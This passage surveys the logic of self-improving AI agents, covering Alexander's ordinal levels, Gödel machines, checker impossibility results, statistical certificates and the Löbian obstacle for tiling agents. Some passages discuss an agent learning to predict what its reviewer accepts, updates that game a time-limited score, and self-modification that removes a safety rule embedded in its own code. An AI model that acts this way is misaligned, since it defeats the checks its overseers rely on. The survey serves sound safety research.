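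An agent can know both the code and the truthfulness of *another* agent. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander arranges infinitely many truthful agents in an order with no infinite descent. Each knows the exact code of every agent, including itself, and knows that all the agents below it are truthful. If the order has an infinite descent, truthful agents cannot all know these things and also know some simple facts about ordinals.

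*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a measure that uses programs as notations for ordinals. A program that prints nothing codes 0. A program that prints only codes of ordinals codes the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose codes it prints. For example, "Print('End')" codes 1 because it prints the program "End", which prints nothing and therefore codes 0. A program that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever codes ω.

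An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it recognises a code. A code is a program, and to recognise one, the agent must know that it codes an ordinal. No agent of this kind recognises all the codes, because no program can list them all.

Alexander proves that if agent A knows both the code and the truthfulness of agent B, then A has a higher level than B:

1. From B's code, A can write a program q that prints every program B knows to code an ordinal.
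2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that q prints only codes of ordinals. A therefore knows that q codes an ordinal.
3. The ordinal that q codes is B's level. Since A recognises q, A's level is higher.

If B recognises codes for all the finite numbers and nothing more, its level is ω. A then recognises a code for ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1. For agents that know the rule about programs that print only codes, the theorem also yields Reinhardt's result without the diagonal lemma, because an agent that knew its own code and truthfulness would have a level higher than its own, which is impossible.

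There is also no infinite sequence of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful, because the agents' levels would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist.

### Does this rule out an intelligence explosion?

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones, and so on. Alexander uses his theorem to cast doubt on this idea. A designer presumably knows its product's code and has made sure it is truthful. In that case the product has a lower level than the designer, and the chain of designs must eventually end.

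Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, extends the argument to self-modification by treating the agent before the rewrite as the designer of the agent after it. Choosing the product at random from several known programs does not avoid the limit, because a designer that knows the product will be truthful must know that each of those programs is truthful. Two designers might avoid the limit if each wrote part of the product and kept that part secret, because neither would know the full code. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, under which no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

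He does not claim his measure captures all of intelligence, and suggests "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. A product with a lower level can still be faster than its designer and better at solving problems. The theorem also puts no fixed limit on the number of generations, because a chain that starts at level ω can drop to any finite level, such as a million, and then descend one step at a time.

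Must a designer know its product's code and truthfulness in the sense that the theorem requires? Knowing the code is a modest requirement when the product is created, because the designer can write q by pasting that code into a simulator, without running the product or predicting its behaviour. The product then starts to learn, but Alexander replies that it can make only finitely many observations by any given time, and that we could tell the designer what they were. Telling the designer changes the comparison, however. If a mathematician teaches the product about a very large ordinal, the product may come to outrank the designer that built it. The theorem shows only that the product does not outrank a designer that has received the same lesson and knows that the product is right to believe it.

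Truthfulness is the weaker premise. Alexander cites Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures. Koellner shows that the remark was about whether mathematics is a human creation, not about machines. It is also false of programs. Anyone can write a short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but nobody knows whether it will ever stop. Alexander also argues that a designer who wants an intelligent product will design it to avoid mathematical falsehoods. The designer may well succeed, but can do so without knowing it.

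Copying shows how demanding the requirement is. Alexander notes that a truthful agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself but cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself, which it cannot know. If an agent cannot know this about an exact copy, we should not assume that designers know it about their products.

In fact, an agent that knows its own code can design a successor with a higher level than its own, without any help:

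1. It writes a program q that prints every program it knows to code an ordinal.
2. If the agent is truthful, q prints only codes of ordinals, and so q codes the agent's own level.
3. The agent builds a successor with its own axioms, an updated self-description and the new axiom "q codes an ordinal".

If the agent is truthful, so is the successor, which recognises a code for the agent's level and therefore ranks higher. The successor and every later generation can repeat the procedure. This does not conflict with Alexander's theorem, because no designer in the chain knows that its successor is truthful. Each has to rely on its own truthfulness without being able to prove it. If the first agent is mistaken about ordinals, q may not code an ordinal, and its descendants will inherit the false axiom.

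## Gödel machines and the limits of checking a rewrite

An agent that knows its own code can try to prove that different code would serve it better. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an algorithm based on this idea. A *Gödel machine* works on its ordinary tasks while searching for proofs about itself, and it rewrites itself when it proves that a particular rewrite would increase its expected reward.

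### Proving that a rewrite pays

The machine's initial software has two parts. The *problem solver* interacts with the world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for a program, called the *switchprog*, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. The switchprog would carry out the rewrite. Proofs start from six groups of axioms:

| Group | What the axioms describe | Example for the Blocks World robot |
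|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | The instruction counter goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Rewards | What actions cost and what inputs are worth | Bumping into a block costs three points |
| Environment | How the world may respond | A released block falls |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and operations on text | The probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up |
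| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the software | The text of the proof searcher |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise expected total reward over the rest of the robot's life |

The initial-state axioms can include the machine's whole program without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher tests short programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or delete a line, but they cannot write an arbitrary sentence into a proof. They can also record an observation as a theorem, for example what certain memory cells contained at a given time step. Such theorems are dated, like the beliefs in active logic. The machine does not record cells whose contents might change while it reads them.

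The search succeeds when it produces a *target theorem* about some time t₁ in the near future:

u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off)

Here u is the utility function. The machine then takes three steps:

1. It checks that there is enough time left before t₁.
2. If there is, it turns the switch on and waits for t₁ to pass.
3. It hands control to the switchprog, which may rewrite everything in memory except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

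The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes.

Finding the first proof could still take an extremely long time. The searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of its time. If there are 100 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 1 in 10⁴⁰, so the search takes about 10⁴⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine can later reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher has to find the proof that justifies the rewrite.

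### What the machine may replace

The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its problem solver, the order in which it tries proofs, and how it divides time between acting and searching for proofs. It can even delete the proof searcher, which would make sense if the best policy were to press one lever forever.

A Gödel machine may also replace or extend its axioms with theorems it has derived from them, which can make proofs shorter. A consistent theory cannot derive a statement of its own consistency, so to add one, the machine would need some other proof that the addition increases reward.

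A Gödel machine can also change its utility function and the form of the target theorem, but only if the old utility function ranks the change as an improvement. Enormous rewards under a new utility function therefore do not help justify a switchprog that would install it.

### What "optimal" is relative to

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* applies to every rewrite that the machine makes because it has proved a target theorem. If the utility function can be formalized and the axioms are consistent, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative, because the "switch off" option represents the machine's whole future without this rewrite, including any better rewrite it would find later.

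Suppose the robot has 100 days left and moves 10 blocks a day. It has found a rewrite that would raise this rate to 11 but delete the searcher. If it keeps searching, it will find another rewrite that raises the rate to 20.

- If that would happen after 95 days, waiting yields 950 + 100 = 1,050 blocks and switching yields 1,100, so the target theorem is true.
- If it would happen after 50 days, waiting yields 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 blocks, so the target theorem is false.

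A rewrite that is optimal in Schmidhuber's sense can therefore be far from the best possible program. It only has to beat what the machine's searcher would find in the time left, judged by the machine's utility function and axioms. To prove that, the machine must also put an upper limit on the value of its own future discoveries, which seems difficult unless a deadline is close.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can be false. If one of the robot's environment axioms is that a shelf has room for ten blocks, when it has room for only five, the robot may prove that it should install a program that puts ten blocks there. The theorem therefore needs axioms that prove only true target theorems.

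Schmidhuber concedes that even with true axioms, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". Some improvements can't be proved from its axioms, and others have proofs too long for its time and memory. He argues that people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. This argument is not very convincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested but could not prove useful.

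### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

A Gödel machine misses some improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their checker V takes the current program p and a candidate q, always halts, and accepts or rejects q. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

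1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0.
2. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that can use its own code. On input 0, q runs V on the pair (p, q). It outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.
3. If V accepts q, then q scores 0, and V has accepted a program that is no improvement.
4. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, and V has rejected an improvement.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some program scores higher than another.

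A checker that relies on proofs makes the mistake in step 4. If V accepts q only when it finds a proof, within a fixed limit, that q is an improvement, then q, like Duclaux and colleagues' program, does the opposite of what V can prove about it. So if V's theory is sound, V finds no proof and rejects q, and q is therefore an improvement. A checker with a higher limit could accept q, but it would wrongly reject the version of q built for it.

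Even without the limit, a sound proof-based check would miss infinitely many improvements. Moser and colleagues point out that a program can list all the improvements that a given theory proves, but not all the true ones, because it would have to recognise every program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about checkers is close to Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They extend the result to the seemingly easier task of finding *some* improvement, if there is one, among proposals from a source whose code we can read. For any search procedure, there is a source that offers only copies of p and one new program q, which outputs 0 if the procedure selects it and 1 if not. The procedure therefore either selects q when it is no improvement or misses q when it is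 the only improvement on offer.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a checker flips coins, halts whatever the outcome, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 for every pair of programs. For each pair, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect checker that uses no randomness, which cannot exist. Hiding the checker's code makes q harder to write, but a q that defeats the checker still exists. The theorems cover only fully automatic checks, not human reviewers.

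These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out good checkers for restricted kinds of update. The counterexample q has to contain the checker or predict it. An agent that writes its own patches can come close to predicting its reviewer by learning from past decisions what the reviewer accepts, even if it knows no recursion theory.

### Updates that raise the score and lower performance

A perfect check becomes possible if the score counts only outputs that arrive within T steps, and if we limit both the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The checker can then run every program for T steps and select one with a higher score whenever there is one. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would need more than T steps to run the whole checker inside itself and so would score 0.

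This guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Program | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

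Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. The checker accepts all three updates, but the final program solves half as many tasks as the original. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the checker. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend mixing such tests with the quick ones.

### Statistical certificates

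A learning system's scores are usually noisy, and nobody has a complete set of axioms for its environment. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes its current version and a candidate, then compares them on fresh samples. It adopts the candidate only if the test supports the conclusion that the candidate's average score is higher.

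One version of the test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction of it on the candidate in each comparison. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the expected amount of money cannot grow, so the chance that the tester's money ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. With α = 2.5%, the tester has to turn one unit into 40 to accept the candidate. The tester can therefore check the results repeatedly and stop early.

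The 2013 MIRI post favoured proofs because small risks add up over many rewrites. Wu and colleagues let the risks add up but make them shrink. If δ is the total risk that the designers accept, attempt number k may use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

For δ = 5%, the first attempt is tested at a level of 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at 0.045%. The levels add up to at most δ, however many attempts there are. The probability of *ever* adopting a candidate that is no improvement is therefore at most 5%, even if earlier results influence later candidates. This requires each test to be valid given everything that came before it, and failed attempts to count toward the total.

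Later tests use stricter significance levels, so they miss more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test accepts a candidate with a true average gain of 0.10, when each comparison yields +1 or −1 and there are at most 512 samples. It accepts the candidate 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level used for the tenth attempt. With so few samples, no test at that level could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

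In one experiment, the system adjusted a setting of a numerical integration method, and its score was the share of 36 integrals that it computed accurately enough. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule:

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a change that was no improvement | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick comparisons only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
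| Quick comparisons, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Quick comparisons, then tests at shrinking levels | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Testing clearly helped here, but shrinking the levels did not. When the integrals had to be ten times more accurate, all three rules gave the same final score without errors, so the extra tests were wasted.

In four further simulated settings, shrinking levels reduced the share of runs with a mistaken adoption from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.20%. Nearly all the mistakes they prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect, rather than harmful ones. Shrinking levels also lowered the final score in all four settings. Where the larger improvements were only 0.10, the system adopted about 0.3 useful changes per run with shrinking levels, compared with 1.3 under the fixed 5% level. The case for shrinking levels therefore depends on much longer runs,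 where a fixed level gives no overall guarantee.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in this way. They compared the first candidate with its predecessor on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and its predecessor alone on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher during development, but it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the system kept the version it had. The experiment shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions in a single run are too few to show how often it goes wrong. The current version of the paper no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements, including those on the image set CIFAR-10 and the simulated landing task LunarLander, because the plotted bounds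 do not support them.

Wu and colleagues do not claim Schmidhuber's optimality. Their test compares two versions on a declared score, not two entire futures as the target theorem does. The test also does not protect against a badly chosen score. In the chain from p₀ to p₃, every update improves the time-limited score, so with enough samples the test would probably accept them all.

### Benchmarks and lineages

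The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 drops the proof requirement and uses benchmark results to decide which changes to its own code to pursue. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, place it among systems that rewrite the code around a language model, such as the code that coordinates its tools. They note that it still depends on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

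Two successors change what the tests measure. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's whole line of descendants will do. This recovers part of what the target theorem covered, since a rewrite may be valuable mainly for the later rewrites it makes possible, but it relies on an estimate instead of a proof. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in limited periods meant to keep the target stable. Wu and colleagues' guarantee would not carry over from one period to the next without further argument, because a certificate issued under one scoring rule does not justify changing that rule.

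### What the system has to believe about itself

Suppose the robot is a Gödel machine considering new software for its arm. It needs axioms about its processor, its current code, its goal and the blocks, and it must derive a conclusion about its own future from them. If even one axiom is false, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite.

The robot acts on a target theorem once it has proved it. It does not need to believe that all its theorems are true, and if it is truthful, it could not know this anyway, since it knows arithmetic and its own code. But if the new software will also act on proofs, the robot has to prove something about the results of acting on them, and this raises the Löbian obstacle.

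A robot with statistical certificates needs none of these beliefs. It can compare the old and new software by running both on sample tasks, and it needs no description of its own code to do so. Its designers must assume that the samples match the declared tasks and that the testing software works. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the tests, the sample data and the record of risk used so far out of the robot's reach, whereas Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite its own checker. Benchmark-driven systems need even less, since a result such as "the new version solved 31 of 50 tasks" is an ordinary observation.

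Löb's theorem does not restrict such observations, because they don't depend on the agent's trust in its own reasoning. But they support fewer conclusions than a proof, which can cover every position the arm could reach. A test covers only the tested positions and, at best, others drawn from the same distribution.

### Does self-simulation give the same guarantee?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang claim that a program that simulates itself can match the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee. They start from John von Neumann's idea that only machines above a certain complexity can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They propose a similar *introspection threshold* for self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and change itself in response. Their basic program simulates its own code for T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself.

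The equation in their main text does not describe this program. It applies the recursion theorem to the function that turns a program into its modified version. Read literally, the equation gives a program that computes exactly what its modified version computes, so the modification does not change its behaviour. Applying the theorem instead to a function that turns any program x into one that simulates x and then outputs the modification gives the intended program.

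To match the Gödel machine, Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluation step with a check for a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem. They replace the modification step with a proof searcher like his, and they add his axioms and utility function. The resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine because it contains the same parts. This equivalence holds for any T, even a single step, so self-simulation adds nothing to the guarantee. The guarantee still depends on the axioms being true. Zhang and colleagues also derive from Rice's theorem that no evaluator can always tell whether a modified program meets its objective.

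Zhang and colleagues also argue that the threshold is necessary, because a system that can make any chosen change to itself must contain a description of itself. Their proof assumes that nothing outside the system supplies its code. A coding agent that opens its own source files violates this assumption. Zhang and colleagues would say that such an agent depends on external support, but reading a file does not obviously limit how far the agent can improve.

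A more useful corollary is that if a safety rule is part of the program's own source, some sequence of modifications can remove it. Only something outside the program's reach can therefore enforce the rule unconditionally. The proof allows an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show that a careful system would ever remove the rule. The corollary does support Wu and colleagues' decision to protect the tests from the candidates.

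Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Some experiments suggest that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can, while others find no such advantage. There is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. A language model could be the initial problem solver in a Gödel machine, since Schmidhuber allows any solver, or it could suggest proofs. In either role, the guarantee would come from the axioms and the proof checker, and the model would not need to simulate itself.

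## Trusting a successor that reasons with the same axioms

If a Gödel machine's new software will also act on proofs, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will turn out well before anyone has seen them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 with much simpler agents. They were looking for agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls these *tiling* agents.

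### Where the proof breaks down

Suppose the robot has a single goal, G, which is that all the blocks end up in one tower. It performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. One possible action is to install a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. If Do(b) means "the successor performs action b", the robot has to prove the last line of this table:

| Line | What the robot needs to prove in T | Where it could come from |
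|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I install the successor, it performs some action b | The successor's code |
| 2 | Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G) | The successor's rule, which is part of its code |
| 3 | □(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G) | "What T proves is true" |
| 4 | Do(b) → G | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If I install the successor, then G | Lines 1 and 4 |

Line 1 is easy if a slow but certain method of building the tower is always available. Line 2 is a fact about a program that the robot can read. Line 3 causes the problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a given b only if T already proves Do(b) → G. The robot would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor would achieve the goal, including knocking the tower over.

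The robot can avoid line 3 if it can simulate its successor, work out that the successor will put the white block on the black one, and check this move itself. But if the robot can work out every move beforehand, the successor saves it no thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that the robot's approval not depend on predicting each of the successor's actions. This requirement is the *Vingean principle*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. The robot may prove general facts, such as that the successor's arm moves only after its program has checked a valid proof, but it may not rely on knowing which proof that will be.

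Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also asked whether a theory T could at least infer "φ(n) for every n" from "for every n, T proves φ(n)". Weaver answers that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Like his assertibility system, such a theory proves that, for every n, it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If it could infer from this that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency.

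Changing the rule of action can make things worse. Suppose the robot may do anything "acceptable", and an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This rule permits every action, although it seems to require a proof of safety sooner or later. For any action b, T proves "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable", so by Löb's theorem T proves that b is acceptable. Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable for the same reason.

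### Postponing forever or never rewriting

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows what would happen if we simply gave line 3 to an agent that is uncertain about its environment and compares expected utilities. The agent has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for each observation and may be as simple as "do nothing". It also has a *suggester*, a clever program that its designers do not fully trust, which proposes an action along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. As long as T is sound, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

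Now suppose that the suggester proposes installing a new agent of the same design. The agent can justify this from three premises:

1. The value of installing the new agent is the average, over what it might observe next, of the value of what it then does.
2. Following the new fallback policy at the next step would be at least as good as taking the old default now.
3. Whatever the new agent observes, its action will be at least as good as its own default.

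The first two premises concern the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. For the third, the old agent can read the new agent's code and show that the new agent will either take its default action or have a proof that its action is at least as good as the default. To conclude that the action is at least as good, the old agent again needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.

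With the diagonal lemma, we can construct a theory that includes this principle about itself, but the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show the danger with the *procrastination paradox*, an example that needs very little logic. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave its program unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so there is no need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

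If the agent instead uses standard set theory, ZFC, without the extra principle, it can't prove the third premise. It then can't use this argument to justify installing even an exact copy of itself. It may not be able to justify doing nothing either, since that also leaves a copy of itself in charge. With the button, though, this weakness helps, because if pressing is the default and the agent can't justify waiting, it presses. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A good repair has to let the agent hand over control without letting it put off its task forever.

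Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have a further difficulty. To rewrite itself, a Gödel machine must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than continuing as a Gödel machine. But it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, then by continuing it might "prove" the merits of a policy that happens to be the best possible. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than continuing. This goes slightly too far, since the machine could still succeed if it could show that no policy would gain much in the time left. But the argument does explain why it is so hard for the machine to put a limit on the value of its future discoveries.

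### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest repair uses a sequence of theories in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because T₇ includes the statement that what T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times in this way before it reaches T₀.

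Starting at a higher level does not remove the limit. An agent at T_ω can choose any finite level for its successor, such as the millionth, but each later successor must use a lower level and so proves less than the one before. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every such line of agents has a last generation that can approve successors by this argument.

The limit does prevent procrastination. The T₇ agent could leave pressing the button to its successor, and each later agent could do the same. But after seven postponements, the T₀ agent has no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it has to press the button.

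### The waterfall

To avoid running out of theories, we could number them the other way, so that T₀ has reflection for T₁, T₁ has reflection for T₂, and so on without end. In its plain form, this construction is inconsistent. The theories are all built in the same way, so T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can therefore prove that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves. Since T₀ has reflection for T₁, it also has reflection for itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

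Herreshoff's *waterfall* blocks this argument by attaching a condition to each reflection principle:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

Here □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁, and ψ(n) says that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in a much stronger theory, such as ZF set theory. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and Tₙ can prove ψ(n) by calculation. Each theory therefore has full reflection for the next. But if the theories are based on Peano arithmetic, they can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, so T₀ can't prove that all its proofs carry over to T₁.

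An agent in the waterfall can approve a successor, which can approve another, and no generation falls below the strength of Peano arithmetic. However, an agent using T₀ must hold the strange belief that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ proves that the fatal argument would work if ψ(n) held for every n, so it also proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which would make ZF inconsistent. If ZF is in fact consistent, T₀ is consistent but unsound.

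The waterfall also leads to the procrastination paradox. At step n, an agent that uses Tₙ can prove that its successor will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that someone will press it. The agent can then conclude by reflection that someone will press it, so it may wait. Every other agent may do the same. Each theory then proves that the button gets pressed at some step, and no finite number of steps without a press refutes this, as with Smullyan's cheque.

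Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory proves that if the next one proves a statement, the statement is true, but only for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can check each case. For example, ψ can be "no block has fallen up to step ℓ". "The button gets pressed at some step" does not have this form, so an agent can't use the sequence to justify waiting forever to press it.

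Fallenstein and Soares show that, despite this restriction, the agent can compare two plans by their total reward if later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts half as much as the one before. After ten steps, all the remaining steps together can contribute at most 1/1024 of the largest possible total. Plan A is at least as good as plan B exactly when, for every pair of cut-off points, A's reward up to the first, plus the most that later steps could add, is at least B's reward up to the second. A program can check each pair, so the claim that A is at least as good as B has the required form.

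### A number that drops at each handover

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second repair, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single theory throughout. It adds a symbol κ to the language of arithmetic. κ stands for some whole number, and the theory, T_κ, does not settle which. Its new axiom, for every formula φ, is

κ > 0 → (□_κ φ → φ[κ\κ−1])

where □_κ means provability in T_κ and φ[κ\κ−1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. In words, if κ is positive, then whatever T_κ proves is true when we lower κ by one. A version for formulas φ(n) covers every n at once.

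The axiom refers to the theory that contains it, but T_κ is consistent, because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the new axiom is true because its "if" part is false.
2. Suppose that the axioms are all true when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n.
3. When κ is n + 1, the new axiom says only that what T_κ proves is true for κ = n, so it is true as well.

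Since κ might be 0, T_κ does not prove κ > 0. It therefore does not prove □_κ φ → φ in general, even for formulas that do not mention κ, so Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent.

To see how handovers work, suppose the robot's goal is to keep blocks from falling. At step t, it performs an action only if T_κ proves that no block will fall from step t through step t + κ if the robot takes it. If it finds no such proof, it switches itself off permanently, which T_κ proves to be safe.

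At the first handover, in step 0, the robot considers installing a successor with the same theory and the same rule. It checks directly that no block will fall during step 0. At step 1 the successor will either switch itself off or act on a proof that no block will fall from step 1 through step 1 + κ. If κ is positive, the axiom lets the robot replace κ with κ − 1 and conclude that no block will fall from step 1 through step κ. If κ is 0, the rule covers only step 0, which the robot has already checked. In both cases no block falls from step 0 through step κ, as the robot's rule requires.

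At step 1, the second robot considers handing over to a third. It checks step 1 directly. The third robot's proof will cover steps 2 through 2 + κ, and the axiom lets the second robot rely on that proof for steps 2 through 1 + κ. The second robot has then covered steps 1 through 1 + κ, so it may also hand over.

If κ were 5, the steps would look like this:

| Robot | Acts at step | Steps its own proof covers | Steps the previous robot can rely on |
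|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 to 5 | None |
| Second | 1 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 6 |

Each handover loses one step of coverage, but the successor also starts one step later, so every robot can use the same rule.

From outside, we know that the theorems of T_κ are true for every value of κ, and therefore that no block ever falls. The robot can't conclude this because it can't prove that κ is positive, so it can't use its successor's proof to rule out a block falling even at step 1. Soares remarks, in the comments on a later forum post, that such agents think they might become inconsistent after κ steps but disregard this because their goals don't extend beyond that point. A designer who wants the blocks to be safe forever therefore has to give the robot a goal that ends at an unknown step.

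This ending also prevents procrastination. If the goal is that the button gets pressed by step t + κ, the robot can't rule out that κ is 0 and the deadline is now, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable. But this also means the robot can't use this argument to put off a task for even one step when waiting would be sensible.

Weaver calls both 2013 constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. His own solution, based on assertibility, also uses an endless sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, …, each greater than the next, which is impossible for actual whole numbers.

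### An attempt with ordinals

A forum user called Squark devised a version of parametric polymorphism in which the goal need not mention κ as a time limit. The agent can ask a black box whether κ is greater than n, and if the box answers yes, the agent may act on a proof that assumes it is. The box always answers yes, but the agent believes κ is an ordinary finite number, so it expects some distant descendant to get the answer no and stop building successors of the same strength.

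*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, which Squark posted in May 2014, tried to correct this expectation by letting κ stand for an ordinal. An agent that verified that κ was at least ω would know that the sequence of successors never ends. It would have to verify that κ was at least ω + 1 to know that its immediate successor would also know this, and at least ω · 2 to know that all its successors would.

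Squark later added a notice that the formalism was wrong. At each handover, the proof replaces κ with its immediate predecessor, but some ordinals, such as ω, don't have one, so the central step fails. Squark left the post online to preserve the discussion below it.

The error does not affect the version with finite κ. Squark compares that version to the waterfall because both keep their strength from one generation to the next but are open to the procrastination paradox. Squark did not consider the paradox serious, since one can avoid it by restricting the agent to goals whose failure would show up after finitely many steps. "No block ever falls" is such a goal, because any fall happens at a particular step, but "the button gets pressed eventually" is not, because however long we wait, somebody could still press it. Fallenstein's sound theories impose much the same restriction, so under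 both repairs, different as they are, the agent can keep handing over to successors indefinitely but cannot have open-ended goals.

### Is the obstacle only about symbols?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects to purely syntactic models on the grounds that formulas describe the world only under an interpretation, and the truth of an agent's conclusions depends on that interpretation. For instance, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling may make no logical mistakes and still draw false conclusions about a game. According to the post, no agent can prove from its logic alone that its interpretation is correct, but every agent that acts on its reasoning has to assume that it is. This assumption applies to any proof, no matter who found it, so an agent should accept its successor's proofs as readily as its own.

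Adding the assumption to the agent's axioms would make them inconsistent, so the post places it outside the logic. One commenter repeatedly asked what the assumption does there. If it affects neither the agent's deductions nor its rule of action, the agent behaves as in the 2013 model and still refuses to install the successor. If it does affect them, the agent is using a stronger logic that includes the claim that the original logic is sound. The agent can then approve successors that use the original logic, but not successors that rely on the same assumption it does.

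The post's author replied that the successor's other beliefs don't matter, as long as it acts only on proofs in the original logic. The commenter pointed out that if the first agent is also limited to such proofs, it can't justify delegating. If it isn't, the successor is weaker than the first agent, as in the countdown from T₇.

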